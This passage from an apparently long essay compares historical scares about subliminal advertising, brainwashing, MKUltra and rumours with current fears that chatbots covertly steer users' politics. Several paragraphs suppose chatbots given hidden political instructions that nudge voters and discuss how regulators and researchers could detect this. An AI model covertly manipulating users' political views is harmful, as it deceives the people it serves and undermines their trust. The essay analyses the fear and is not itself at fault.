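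Other experiments come closer to advertising. Hawkins flashed "Coke" 40 times in about 15 minutes, for 2.7 milliseconds each time, and people reported more thirst than a group shown a nonsense syllable. In 1980 Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc found that people preferred octagons they had unknowingly seen to shapes they hadn't. Brannon and Brock, who recount both experiments, object that advertisers need people to act, not merely to like a shape. Writing in the 1990s, they knew of no subliminal effect that lasted more than a few minutes.

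In the most relevant study, from 2006, people who saw hidden flashes of the brand name Lipton Ice were more likely to choose it as a drink, but only if they were already thirsty, as Scientific American notes. The researchers thought the flashes made the name come to mind more easily. That explanation is awkward for Vicary, according to the BBC's *Does subliminal advertising actually work?*, because it implies the method shouldn't work for Coca-Cola, which everybody already has in mind.

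A few studies have reported stronger effects. In one from 2007, students who had seen hidden words such as "talent" before a practice exam did better on a real one up to four days later. This result calls for caution because similar findings about unnoticed cues have often failed when other laboratories tried to repeat them. Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski (1999) defended the laboratory effects but limited their case to methods with solid evidence. They left out self-help tapes, backward messages in music and words hidden in pictures because research had "shown convincingly" that none of them works.

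### Belief lasted, but did trust fall?

The failed tests did little to stop the story from spreading. Nine months after it broke, 41 percent of Americans in one survey had heard of subliminal advertising. In the early 1980s, two decades after Vicary's retreat, 81 percent had, and more than 68 percent of those, or at least 55 percent of all respondents, thought it worked, according to polls that Pratkanis collects. Rogers and Seiler, in *The Answer is No* (1994), reported that at least three-quarters of American adults believed advertisers deliberately used it. The polls asked different questions, so they don't form a single trend, but many Americans clearly still believed in subliminal advertising after the original evidence for it was gone.

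Wilson Bryan Key added to the scare with his 1973 bestseller *Subliminal Seduction*, which claimed that advertisers hid the word "sex" in the ice cubes of a gin advertisement. Key reported that 62 percent of more than a thousand viewers had felt "aroused", "romantic" or "sensuous", but he never showed anyone the same advertisement without the supposed word. About half of Pratkanis's university students had first heard of subliminal persuasion at high school, where some teachers had them search magazines for hidden images.

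Advertisers denied using subliminal techniques, but their denials had little effect and, like the accused minister's, were weak evidence. Rogers and Seiler surveyed agencies, their clients and media producers and concluded that none of these groups used the technique. The industry's trade association ran a newspaper advertisement about people who had been searching for breasts in ice cubes since 1957.

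It is much harder to say whether any of this reduced trust in advertisers or broadcasters. AEF's *“Subliminal” Advertising*, a teaching text from an advertising education body, asserts that the story increased suspicion of the industry, but gives no measurement. The polls asked whether people had heard of the technique and whether they thought it worked or was in use, so they can't show whether people came to trust commercials, networks or news bulletins less.

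Existing distrust may also have made people more afraid of subliminal advertising. The historian Fullerton (2010), in *A virtual social H‐bomb*, attributes the strength of the reaction to the paranoid and fearful intellectual climate of the time. Key accused government and business of conspiring to control minds, and his books sold in the 1970s, when Americans were already losing faith in both. A poll that found believers in subliminal persuasion to be less trusting would therefore be weak evidence that the belief reduces trust, because distrustful people are also readier to believe in it.

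The limited indirect evidence suggests a modest effect. Few citizens complained in 1957. A panel at the American Psychological Association's 1958 convention saw no visible danger to the public, and The Straight Dope dates a decline in popular anxiety from about then. By the early 1990s, a tape industry worth more than $50 million was using the supposed power to bypass the conscious mind as a selling point. People can evidently believe in hidden influence for decades without changing much about how they live.

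The fear did some visible harm. In 1990 two families sued the rock band Judas Priest, claiming that a hidden "Do it" in a song had led two young men to suicide. The band won, but Brannon and Brock report that the judge found hidden words on the record and merely thought them unintentional, which gave believers a reason to keep believing. In 1984 a House subcommittee was still hearing witnesses speculate about subliminal messages that could promote good driving or control people's thoughts. Fairleigh Dickinson University's magazine calls the exchange almost comical.

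### Laws against subliminal techniques

Broadcasters were the first to ban subliminal advertising. All three American television networks had done so by the time of Vicary's Washington demonstration, and the National Association of Broadcasters followed in June 1958. Britain and Australia banned it outright. Representative Wright of Texas introduced a bill that would have punished each offence with a fine of up to $5,000, 30 days in jail or both, but Congress never passed a federal ban.

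In November 1957 the FCC's chairman told members of Congress that the commission couldn't censor broadcasts but could consider a station's advertising when its licence came up for renewal. He also said he doubted that it had full authority over subliminal advertising. Pratkanis writes that the FCC ruled that subliminal messages could cost a station its licence, while Vokey writes that it made no such regulation and pointed to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission made its clearest statement only in January 1974, after a television commercial for a children's game had flashed the words "Get it". It declared such broadcasts contrary to the public interest whether or not they worked, because the broadcaster intended to deceive. This policy statement wasn't a detailed rule, but it gave the commission a reason to object that didn't depend on Vicary's numbers.

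European law took a similar line at first. A 1989 directive simply told television advertisers not to use subliminal techniques. The EU's AI Act requires far more proof. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

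In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to interpret the ban. One of their examples, similar to Vicary's cinema, is an AI system that flashes text or images during a video too quickly for viewers to consciously notice. Under the guidelines, a subliminal technique is illegal only if the ban's other conditions are also met, and lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. An AI system that flashed "Eat Popcorn" at filmgoers would probably not violate Article 5, since it would be unlikely to change their decisions and buying popcorn isn't a significant harm. The same flashes on television would have gone against the FCC's 1974 statement.

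Under the AI Act, a regulator would probably have to argue that a chatbot with hidden political instructions was manipulative or deceptive rather than subliminal, because its users can read every word it writes. The regulator would then have to show that the chatbot affected people's decisions and was likely to cause harm, which would be difficult if the effect were as small as the one Velez and colleagues measured over eight weeks. A rule against the deception itself would be easier to enforce and would not require officials to tell the public that the manipulation works.

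### Where the comparison with AI fails

Vicary's flashes had no measured effect, but conversations with chatbots do change political opinions, so it would be wrong to dismiss concern about them as another subliminal advertising scare. The comparison fits hidden nudges better than open argument.

A test that finds no effect is also weaker evidence when the technology keeps changing. Human eyesight has not improved since 1958, so the Canadian broadcast is still good evidence about flashed messages. But AI companies release new models every few months, so a near-zero effect for one chatbot may not hold for its successors.

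The most important difference is that the fear of AI manipulation gives people a direct reason to doubt recordings, official statements and election results. Subliminal messages were supposed to be in advertisements, which people already discounted and did not need as evidence. Believing in them gave a viewer no particular reason to reject a film of a politician taking a bribe. The lack of any recorded collapse in trust after 1957 is therefore only weak reassurance about what the fear of AI manipulation could do.

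## The brainwashing scare

Americans in the 1950s also feared brainwashing, and this fear gave them a direct reason to doubt one another's word. Brainwashing, in the popular sense, is a secret technique that replaces a person's beliefs and convinces them that the new ones are their own. Anyone who believes in such a technique has a reason to disregard whatever its supposed victims say, including any denial that they were manipulated.

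### How the prisoners seemed to prove it

Edward Hunter, an American journalist who had worked in wartime intelligence and then with the CIA, popularized the word "brainwashing". In *The history of brainwashing*, Pick traces it to an article Hunter wrote for the *Miami News* in September 1950, three months into the Korean War, about Chinese people whom the Communists had pressed into joining the party. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Brainwashing*, the original Chinese expression referred to correcting someone's political attitudes. Hunter made it sound more like sorcery, as in a passage The New Republic quotes in which "a fog settles over the patient's mind".

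Events soon seemed to prove him right. The public already knew about Cardinal Mindszenty of Hungary, who had confessed to invented crimes after his arrest in the 1940s and seemed unlike himself. Then captured American airmen confessed, on film and tape, to dropping germ weapons on Korea and China. When the war ended, 21 American prisoners said they would rather live in China than go home. According to the historian Rebecca Lemov in Harvard Gazette's *Brainwashing?* (2025), CIA director Allen Dulles declared that the Communists had converted these men against their will.

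All of this really happened, but the public saw only the results, such as a cardinal or a pilot calmly reciting falsehoods, and had to guess at the cause.

### What the investigators found

According to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*, the CIA commissioned two Cornell doctors, Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, to find out how the Communists did it. In *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"*, Hinkle and Wolff (1956) describe giving physical, neurological and psychiatric examinations to people who had just come out of Communist prisons. They observed some of them for weeks, followed up over months, and checked their accounts with families and friends. The subjects included soldiers and civilians, some who had resisted and some who had defected. Hinkle and Wolff also used Army and Air Force studies and consulted unnamed experts on the Communist police.

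They found refined versions of old police methods, many of which predated the Russian Revolution. In the Soviet version, jailers kept a prisoner alone, cold, short of sleep and ignorant of his fate until he was desperate for company. He could talk only to his interrogator, so he came to depend on him. The interrogator used the prisoner's life story to shame him, rejected one confession after another, and showed warmth when the prisoner came closer to the required version. In Chinese prisons, six or eight cellmates applied much of the pressure. They criticised the newcomer day and night and accepted him only once he had adopted their views, which could take years.

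The doctors also studied Western civilians whom newspapers had called "brain-washed" because they left Chinese prisons praising their captors. These people had spoken fluent Chinese and sympathised with socialism long before their arrest, and they had few ties at home. Their new enthusiasm lasted up to several months, and then most returned to roughly their old opinions.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein describes interviewing American soldiers as the Army processed them for their return, which left little time for psychological tests. He concluded that the feared programme was intensive indoctrination. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton held long interviews in Hong Kong with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through what the Chinese authorities called "thought reform". He described constant confession, group pressure and control over everything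 a person heard. In *March to Calumny*, the sociologist Albert Biderman, who had analysed interviews with surviving airmen for the Air Force, re-examined the evidence of collaboration.

The numbers are easier to judge against the total number of prisoners. In *POW* (1955), the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War counted 7,190 captured Americans, of whom 4,428 survived. The Korean War Educator gives slightly different figures. Biderman's count of converts comes from *Collaboration in Korea*, Time's review of his book.

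| What prisoners did | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed a germ-warfare confession | 38 | 78 airmen under pressure to sign | 49% |
| Committed a chargeable serious offence | at most 192 | 4,428 survivors | 4.3% |
| Refused to go home | 21 | about 4,440 survivors | 0.5% |
| Succumbed to brainwashing, in Biderman's view | 12 | 4,000-odd prisoners | 0.3% |

Captors who beat, froze and starved airmen got false confessions from about half of them. The public took these confessions as proof of conversion, but hardly any prisoners had changed their beliefs.

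The committee was defending the armed forces' reputation, so it had a motive to reassure. It didn't reject the word "brainwashing" entirely, saying that captors had brainwashed some prisoners to get confessions but had only indoctrinated most prisoners. It also found that the captors had used no drugs, because withholding food or sleep worked as well and was more practical.

Researchers still disagree about the 21, but neither of these two explanations requires a secret technique. Hinkle and Wolff thought few of them cared about Communism. Most had informed on other prisoners or collaborated, expected charges at home, and believed promises of education and a better living in China. Lemov, interviewed in Publishers Weekly's *Your Mind Is Not Your Own* (2025), thinks they were genuine converts, although the conversions didn't last. She points out that they had lost toes to frostbite or up to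 half their body weight, and had watched friends die.

Far more prisoners on the other side refused to go home. About two-thirds of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan rather than return to Communist China, according to *The Hijacked War*. If refusing to go home proved brainwashing, the Americans and their allies would have been much better at it than the Chinese. Prisoners in their camps were certainly under pressure. Asian Review of Books' *The Interrogation Rooms of the Korean War* describes indoctrination on an "industrial scale" at the camp on Koje island. But many of the men also had political reasons for preferring Taiwan, and Americans readily accepted those reasons as the men's own.

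### Suspicion of the men who came home

According to Biderman, military officials who wanted stricter discipline spread the claim that one prisoner in three had collaborated. That would be almost 1,500 men, nearly eight times the number the committee thought could be charged. Most of the "collaboration" was trivial or unavoidable, such as writing home on the only paper available, which had doves of peace printed on it. Some of the serious cases involved men who had resisted hardest, drawn the worst punishment and finally broken down.

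According to *Name, Rank, and Serial Number*, a history of these prisoners, they came home to "shame and suspicion", and the Army and friendly commentators used them in a campaign urging the nation to raise tougher sons. *Asian Review of Books* reports that the authorities identified three supposed "sleepers", agents waiting for orders, and hundreds of collaborators, who kept the FBI busy for years. A sleeper is supposed to act normally, so a returned prisoner could not clear himself by living quietly.

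Some suspicion was reasonable, because a minority had betrayed other prisoners. But the exaggerated claims cast suspicion on thousands of others. Biderman thought the Communists' greatest propaganda success was with the American public, which readily believed the worst of its own soldiers.

### MKUltra

Fear of enemy mind control also helped start a secret programme of human experiments. MKUltra, which the CIA's director approved in April 1953, studied how to control people's behaviour with drugs and other means. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) reports an earlier Senate inquiry's finding that belief in enemy drugging and brainwashing had created "considerable pressure" for a defensive programme. A CIA officer who worked with LSD recalled that he and his colleagues "were literally terrified" of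 the drug in enemy hands.

The scare over Korea was only one cause of the research. The Navy had begun testing "truth drugs" in 1947, three years before Hunter's article, after reports of amazing Soviet results. The CIA soon wanted the techniques for its own use. Richard Helms, who proposed MKUltra, wrote that the research had "offensive potential" and would also show what an enemy could do in theory.

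The surviving financial records list 149 subprojects, many of them on drugs or behaviour, and the work involved 86 universities and other institutions. In the worst part of the programme, undercover narcotics officers gave people LSD without their knowledge. In November 1953 CIA scientists put the drug in a bottle of liqueur at a meeting with Army colleagues. Frank Olson, one of those who drank it, developed symptoms of paranoia and fell to his death from a hotel window nine days later. The CIA hid the circumstances from his family. Harold Blauer had died in January 1953 after an injection of a mescaline derivative in a separate Army experiment.

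By 1956 the CIA had good reason to doubt that the enemy had a secret technique. Hinkle and Wolff had delivered their findings, and the agency's own *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* called brainwashing an "unfortunate term" and discouraged its uncritical use. But the tests on unwitting people continued until 1963, when the CIA's inspector general discovered them. Even then Helms argued that the agency had to keep up with "enemy capabilities" and maintain an offensive capability.

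John Gittinger, a psychologist who had spent 26 years at the CIA, told the senators in 1977 that by about 1962 he was satisfied that brainwashing as an "esoteric device" did not exist. Isolation and long interrogation under stress were enough to explain the results. He complained that *The Manchurian Candidate*, a 1962 film about a brainwashed assassin, had "made something impossible look plausible".

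An accurate report therefore didn't end the programme, partly because very few people knew enough about it to object. The inquiry found no evidence that the CIA had ever told Congress about the programme, and the agency had suspended its normal internal controls. MKUltra also gave later generations a sound reason for suspicion, since a government agency really had drugged unsuspecting citizens and then, in 1973, destroyed most of the records.

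### The cult disputes

Melton's *Brainwashing and the Cults* recounts that in the late 1970s, brainwashing became a popular explanation for the apparently sudden rise of unfamiliar religious movements. The experts involved included the psychologist Margaret Singer and the psychiatrist Louis West, who had evaluated prisoners returning from Korea and later studied "abusive groups", according to the Society for Military Psychology's *Spotlight on History*.

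Patricia Hearst's trial in 1976 publicly linked the two subjects. A small revolutionary group had kidnapped and abused Hearst, a 19-year-old heiress, and a camera later filmed her robbing a bank with them. Four experts testified that her captors had treated her the way the Chinese had treated their prisoners, but the jury convicted her.

Members of new religions had usually not been kidnapped into joining. Some parents nevertheless hired "deprogrammers", who seized adult converts, confined them in a house or motel room, and argued with them for days until they renounced the group. The legal case for this relied on the claim that the converts had been brainwashed. The argument, as its critic Dick Anthony summarises it, is that freedom of religion requires freedom of thought, so the constitution doesn't protect a conversion the convert didn't freely choose.

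The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Peterson v. Sorlien*. A young woman's parents had taken her to a house for deprogramming, where she resisted for about three days and then appeared to go along with it. She later returned to her religious group and sued. The court found no false imprisonment because it believed she had regained her capacity to consent only after the first three days. It therefore accepted her apparent agreement as her own decision, but took her earlier refusal as a sign that she couldn't yet decide for herself.

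Recruitment evidence doesn't fit the idea that cults had an irresistible technique. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended residential workshops of the Unification Church (the "Moonies") in the London area in 1979. Around 90 percent did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. Attendees were presumably more curious than average, so the church would probably have recruited an even smaller share of the general public. Thomas Robbins pointed out that cults, unlike prison camps, generally cannot hold members by force, and that many members leave voluntarily. He still thought models of coercive persuasion had some use in studying authoritarian groups.

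The profession's judgment was less clear than both sides have sometimes claimed. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association (APA) refused to endorse a report that a task force chaired by Singer had written on deceptive and indirect persuasion. The board said the report lacked scientific rigour and even-handedness, but added that it didn't have enough information to take a position of its own. The APA had also joined a court brief that called the theory of coercive persuasion in cults scientifically unaccepted, but later withdrew.

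The best-known ruling is *US v. Fishman* (1990). Steven Fishman faced 11 counts of mail fraud for cheating courts out of settlement money between 1983 and 1988. He pleaded insanity, partly on the ground that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. The government replied that he hadn't joined until 1986, after most of the offences. A federal court in California allowed expert testimony about his state of mind but excluded the theory of thought reform by religious cults because scientists didn't generally accept it.

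The judge objected to the theory that the experts had built on Lifton's and Schein's books, but called the books themselves the "foundational scientific scholarship" on brainwashing and said they had found coercive persuasion to be real and remarkably effective. *The Fall of Brainwashing Theories in the Late Twentieth Century*, published in Bitter Winter, a magazine hostile to the anti-cult movement, therefore goes too far in presenting the ruling as a rejection of brainwashing altogether.

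Some scholars think their colleagues dismissed the idea of brainwashing too quickly. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki lived and prayed with many religious groups. In *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*, he describes how some members lost weight, withdrew and seemed to be "in a different world". He first took this for a spiritual crisis but changed his mind after reading Lifton and Schein. He later argued that brainwashing serves to keep members rather than recruit them, because it makes leaving feel unbearable.

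Barker's figures for people who never joined can't refute that theory. Her figures for people who left count more against it, although groups could use a technique only on their most committed members and still have high turnover. Zablocki's version is much narrower than the popular one, and an observer could test it by comparing members who find it hard to leave with those who don't.

### What the accusation does to testimony

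Calling people brainwashed discredits what they say about themselves. Suppose a convert says that she joined a group freely and is happy there. Like the accused minister's denial, her statement carries almost no information about whether she was brainwashed, because a sincere member and a brainwashed one would both say it. If she denounces the group instead, listeners take it as a sign of recovery, so they believe her only if she agrees with them.

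The accusation can sound compassionate. Krishnan makes this point in *Dirty Minds* (2025), where he observes that talk of brainwashing turns people with offensive beliefs into victims, "perhaps in need of treatment", instead of agents. A victim deserves more sympathy than a traitor, but nobody has to answer a victim's arguments. (Some defendants, including Hearst and Fishman, have accepted this loss of standing because it might excuse what they did.)

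Discounting what people say is sometimes justified. Listeners were right not to believe Mindszenty's confession, because his captors had deprived him of sleep and had complete control over him. That was evidence of coercion regardless of whether listeners disliked his words. An accusation of brainwashing is unjustified when the only evidence of manipulation is the opinion itself, as when someone reasons that nobody could sincerely believe such a thing.

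Hinkle and Wolff had a better test, which was to wait until people were free and safe and see what they said over the following months. Deprogrammers instead locked up converts, kept them away from their friends and argued with them until they gave in, so a convert's renunciation was little better evidence than a prison confession. *Remembering Brainwashing*, from the History News Network, describes how American interrogators in the "war on terror" borrowed the methods that China had used on American prisoners. One of their training charts came from an article by Biderman about how Communist captors had extracted false confessions.

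In *The Instability of Truth*, Lemov (2025) argues that brainwashing is real, can happen to anyone and "erases itself", so people often don't notice it while it is happening. She thinks it works more on emotions than on ideas, and that intelligence doesn't protect against it. She extends the idea to social media and AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners. In her account, a stream of shocks disorients users, their feeds cut them off from other sources, and the system then draws on its data about each of them. She calls the result "hyper-persuasion".

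Her description of the camps agrees well with Hinkle and Wolff's, but the extension to AI is weaker. More than a third of the American prisoners in Korea died, and the survivors couldn't leave, whereas someone with a companion app can close it, even if loneliness or habit makes that hard. Personal tailoring also added little in the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues. But that study tested single political conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, and a companion someone has confided in for a year might have more influence.

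The claim that brainwashing erases itself carries another risk. It is a fair warning to people thinking about their own habits, but applied to others, it makes their denials worthless as evidence. If a user says her AI companion has done her good, a listener who accepts Lemov's claim can always reply that she would say that even if she had been brainwashed. To find out whether she is right, the listener would need other evidence, such as whether she has lost touch with her friends, whether she can stop using the app, and what she says about it after a few months without it.

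## What rumour research shows about how such fears spread

Most people who think AI is secretly steering voters have heard about it from someone else rather than seen it happen. Often they heard it as a rumour, which is an unverified claim that people pass on while trying to make sense of an uncertain or threatening situation. Rumours can be true, as a rumour in 1955 that the CIA was drugging unsuspecting Americans would have been. Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird, who study online rumours at the University of Washington, argue in *Rumors Have Rules*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that rumours can be especially valuable when a company or government has a reason to hide what it knows.

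### Rumours from an earthquake and a war

The psychologist Jamuna Prasad studied the rumours that spread after a severe earthquake in India in 1934. Most of the widespread ones predicted that even worse disasters would happen very soon, which is odd if people repeat stories to comfort themselves. *Experiencing the Extraordinary and the Ordinary* describes Prasad's approach as "social" because he wouldn't analyse individuals apart from the crowd around them. In 1950 he published more material from this earthquake and later ones, partly in response to an American book that treated rumour as an individual experience.

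Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, the psychologists who wrote that book, studied rumour in the United States during the Second World War. In a 1945 paper (reprinted in Schramm, 1960, *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*), they suggest why frightening stories appeal to frightened people. Someone who felt a vague dread after the attack on Pearl Harbor could explain the feeling by believing that the Japanese had wiped out the American fleet, and could feel less alone by telling a neighbour. The same explanation would fit Prasad's survivors, who were already afraid and may have wanted a reason for their fear.

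Their colleague Robert Knapp sorted between 1,000 and 1,100 American rumours from 1942. He classed 66 percent as hostile, 25 percent as fearful and 2 percent as wishful, and couldn't classify the other 7 percent. The hostile rumours portrayed some group as disloyal or incompetent. One was that the Russians were greasing their guns with American butter. In one fearful rumour, the accidental sinking of a coal ship near the Cape Cod Canal became a torpedo attack that killed thousands of nurses.

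These shares probably exaggerate how hostile wartime talk was. Atlas Obscura's *During WWII, ‘Rumor Clinics’ Were Set Up to Dispel Morale-Damaging Gossip* describes how Knapp's project gathered rumours through a Boston newspaper, 300 volunteer "morale wardens" such as bartenders and waitresses, and national magazines. One appeal to readers was for "wild, damaging, morale-eroding stories", so few people would have sent in cheerful ones. The mix also changed with events, and as victory approached, almost all the rumours were about the end of the fighting.

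A rumour that AI is steering voters can be both fearful and hostile, since it describes a danger and usually blames a company, a party or a foreign government for it. Wartime officials thought hostile rumours did the most damage to unity. But Knapp's figures only count what people repeated, so they can't show whether the rumours made anyone trust the Army or the Russians less.

### What retelling does to a story

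Rumours are hard to follow from person to person, so Allport and Postman recreated the process in an experiment. They projected a picture, such as a battle or a scene in a subway car, and someone described about 20 of its details to a volunteer who couldn't see it. That volunteer repeated the description to a second, who repeated it to a third, until it had passed through six or seven people, while an audience compared each version with the picture. More than 40 groups took part, including students, soldiers and police officers.

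In Allport and Postman's experiments, about 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, mostly in the first few. They called this levelling. It left a short statement that people could repeat almost word for word. In sharpening, the remaining details became more prominent, as when one large figure in a picture became four. In assimilation, people reshaped the story to fit what they expected or cared about. An ambulance loaded with explosives became one carrying medical supplies. In more than half of the experiments with one picture, a razor moved from a white man's hand to a Black man's.

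The volunteers were trying to be accurate and had no personal stake in the story, so Allport and Postman thought real rumours would be distorted even more. That seems right for the razor but is less clear for the lost details. People gave about twice as many details without an audience, and the volunteers couldn't ask questions the way people can in ordinary conversation, so the 70 percent figure may be too high for gossip between friends.

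Findings about AI persuasion are easy to distort in this way. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot's hidden instructions are easier to remember than their tiny effect. After a few retellings, the story could easily become "researchers proved that chatbots secretly change your politics" without anyone lying.

Later research doesn't support Allport and Postman's conclusion that a rumour is never a valid guide to belief. In *Rumors during organizational change*, the psychologists Bordia and DiFonzo report that employees are often very good at finding out the facts when they want them and have the means to check. People are less accurate when they repeat a story to fit in with a group or to hurt someone.

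### Importance times ambiguity

Allport and Postman's best-known proposal is a formula, often called the basic law of rumour:

R ~ i × a

R is the strength of the rumour, i is how important the subject is to the people concerned, and a is how ambiguous the evidence is to them.

Suppose a rumour spreads a week before a close election that a popular chatbot is steering voters towards one candidate. On a scale from 0 to 1, it might score 0.9 for importance, because the winner will govern everyone who hears the rumour, and 0.8 for ambiguity, because hardly anyone can tell whether it is true. Multiplying the two scores gives the rumour a strength of 0.72. These numbers are invented, because there is no agreed scale for importance or ambiguity.

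Suppose the company publishes the chatbot's instructions and testers trusted by everyone examine the system. Ambiguity then falls to zero, and so does the product of importance and ambiguity. This would happen even if the testers found that the chatbot *was* steering voters. People would be angry and talk about it constantly, but they would be discussing an established fact. If the chatbot were instead steering the election of a chess club's treasurer in another country, the evidence might still be unclear, but importance would be close to zero and nobody would repeat the story. Adding the two terms instead of multiplying them would wrongly predict rumours about an important subject even when everyone knew the facts.

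Election officials can't make an election unimportant, so on this formula they can weaken the rumour only by reducing ambiguity. That takes more than publishing the facts, because ambiguity, according to Allport and Postman, comes from missing news, conflicting reports, and distrust of the people who supply the news. In February 1942 they asked about 200 college students whether the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the government had admitted, and 68 percent thought so. Among students who knew of President Roosevelt's denial a few days later, about 44 percent still did. The official figures were available to all of them, but the government was censoring war news, which gave them some reason to doubt the figures. For those who did, the extent of the losses remained uncertain.

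Allport and Postman's formula was a conjecture, adapted from research on how people make predictions rather than derived from data on rumours. Few researchers have tested it directly. Importance proved hard to measure, and the formula leaves out emotion and whether people believe the story.

### Anxiety, belief and trust

Of the factors thought to help rumours spread, ambiguity has the best early evidence. Bordia and DiFonzo recount a 1955 experiment in which Schachter and Burdick planted a rumour at a girls' school that someone had stolen examination papers. In some classes they also had a girl called out of the room without explanation. Girls who saw this passed the rumour on at nearly twice the rate of those who didn't.

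The psychologist Ralph Rosnow later revised the formula, proposing that people spread rumours when they feel anxious and uncertain, when the outcome affects them, and when they find the story believable. For *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, DiFonzo and Bordia surveyed senior communications executives about rumours they had dealt with. The answers supported a similar account, in which uncertainty made people anxious partly by making them feel less in control, and importance affected rumour activity through anxiety. The executives were recalling other people's feelings, though, so their answers are weak evidence of what those people felt.

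Whether people believe a rumour may matter more to its spread than how anxious it makes them. *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission* (2006) reports two field experiments in which belief strongly affected whether people passed a rumour on, while anxiety typically had no overall effect. Belief mattered most for the most frightening rumours, although Rosnow had expected very anxious people to be less careful about whether a story was plausible. On this evidence, a terrifying story about AI won't spread well unless people also find it credible.

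The study most relevant to the concern about trust followed employees of a manufacturing division that was cutting its workforce in half. Bordia and DiFonzo surveyed them twice before management announced the layoffs and twice after, asking how many rumours they had heard in the past month and how many they had passed on. In every survey, more anxious employees passed on a larger share of the rumours they had heard, as did more uncertain employees.

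Employees who trusted management spread rumours mainly when they were anxious or uncertain, while those who distrusted it spread them regardless. Their written comments suggested that many wanted revenge for what they saw as a broken promise. If the same is true of AI companies, calming the public would do little to stop people who already resent those companies from repeating damaging stories about them.

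Rumours and distrust also seemed to reinforce each other. Distrust makes official information less convincing, which leaves more room for rumour, and employees who repeatedly heard negative rumours later distrusted the company more than their earlier distrust would have predicted. Talking didn't relieve their worries, since those who heard more rumours in the first survey were more anxious and uncertain in the second.

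This is better evidence than a single poll because Bordia and DiFonzo accounted for earlier distrust, but it doesn't prove that the rumours caused the change. People in the departments with the most to lose may have heard more rumours and lost more trust for the same reason. The threat was also real. Management was about to cut half the jobs, and may not have deserved much of the trust it lost. An honest election office facing false rumours might lose trust in the same way, but the factory study can't establish that.

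### Why hidden AI influence invites rumours

Users can't see covert AI influence, and the few people who can examine a chatbot's instructions mostly work for its owner or need the owner's permission. This makes the subject very ambiguous in the formula's terms. It is also important, because the rumour concerns who governs and whether people's opinions are their own.

That ambiguity is also likely to last. In the factory, anxiety and uncertainty peaked just before the announcement and fell after it, although the news was terrible and the layoffs had yet to happen. Employees at least knew what was coming. A rumour about hidden steering has no scheduled announcement to resolve it. An election result won't settle it either, because a narrow win looks the same whether or not a chatbot changed a few thousand votes.

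Brown and Almquist (2026), in *You Have to See It to Believe It*, studied a recent rumour about the comet 3I/ATLAS. After astronomers discovered the comet, users of UFO forums on Reddit presented it as proof of non-human intelligence. Brown and Almquist examined 825,287 posts by 109,143 users in six forums and concluded that people hardly ever took up the idea without first seeing others discuss it. Interest lasted for months, and then belief collapsed in the face of scientific consensus. Astronomers in many countries could observe the comet with their own telescopes. A rumour about a chatbot may be harder to settle, because outsiders can question the chatbot but only its owner can fully inspect it.

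People may act on a rumour without believing it. Bordia and DiFonzo attribute this to a "better safe than sorry" attitude, since people usually give a loss more weight than an equal gain. A voter who thinks the story about the chatbot is probably false might still ignore what the chatbot tells her about polling hours, in case the story is true.

None of this shows how common such rumours are. Nobody seems to have collected rumours about AI steering as Knapp collected wartime ones, and many important, ambiguous subjects attract little gossip. The formula suggests that this rumour would be hard to stop once people found it believable, but it can't predict how many people will.

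### Old damage in Seattle

In the spring of 1954, thousands of people in Washington State found mysterious pits in their car windshields. *Mass Delusions and Hysterias* (Bartholomew and Goode, 2000) describes the episode, drawing on a 1958 study by the sociologists Nahum Medalia and Otto Larsen. Seattle newspapers first reported damage on 23 March, in a city 80 miles to the north, and over the next three weeks the reports moved closer. On 13 April, according to The Oregon Statesman's *Windshield Cracking Spreads To 3rd County in Washington* (1954), officials hunting the vandals had concluded that they must be firing from the sidewalk or using a missile with a curved path.

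Reports of pitted windshields reached Seattle on the night of 14 April. By the end of the next day, the city's police had answered 242 calls about more than 3,000 vehicles, and the mayor had asked President Eisenhower for help. Some residents thought sand fleas had laid eggs in the glass. Many blamed fallout from US hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific.

The pits were real, but they had built up over years of driving, and drivers noticed them only when they began to look at their windshields instead of through them. Improbable Research's *History of mystery pits* (2008) reports that police found the pits mostly on older cars, while new cars on the same lots had none. Fallout would have landed on both. A police laboratory official blamed "95 per cent public hysteria", according to WGBH's *The Windshield Pitting Mystery of 1954* (2015). That is unfair to the drivers, who were right that their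 windshields were pitted and wrong only about when and how it happened.

A warning about AI could have the same effect. Someone who has just read that chatbots steer their users may notice a slanted sentence they would have overlooked a week earlier, much as Canadian television viewers in 1958 noticed their own hunger after hearing about hidden advertising. The sentence may really be slanted, but to learn whether anyone slanted it on purpose, the reader would need a comparison like the new cars, such as answers from a chatbot known to have no hidden instructions.

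The scare ended quickly. Seattle police logged 46 claims on 16 April, 10 on the 17th and none after that. Spiro and Starbird suggest that people trusted the authorities who debunked the story, while Medalia and Larsen thought that reporting the damage had relieved some of the tension over the bomb tests. Either way, the episode is a poor guide to what happens when people suspect the authorities themselves.

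### The "War of the Worlds" panic

On 30 October 1938 Orson Welles broadcast a radio play about a Martian invasion, written partly as news bulletins. The next day's *New York Times* ran the headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact", and the broadcast became the standard example of how easily mass media can terrify the public.

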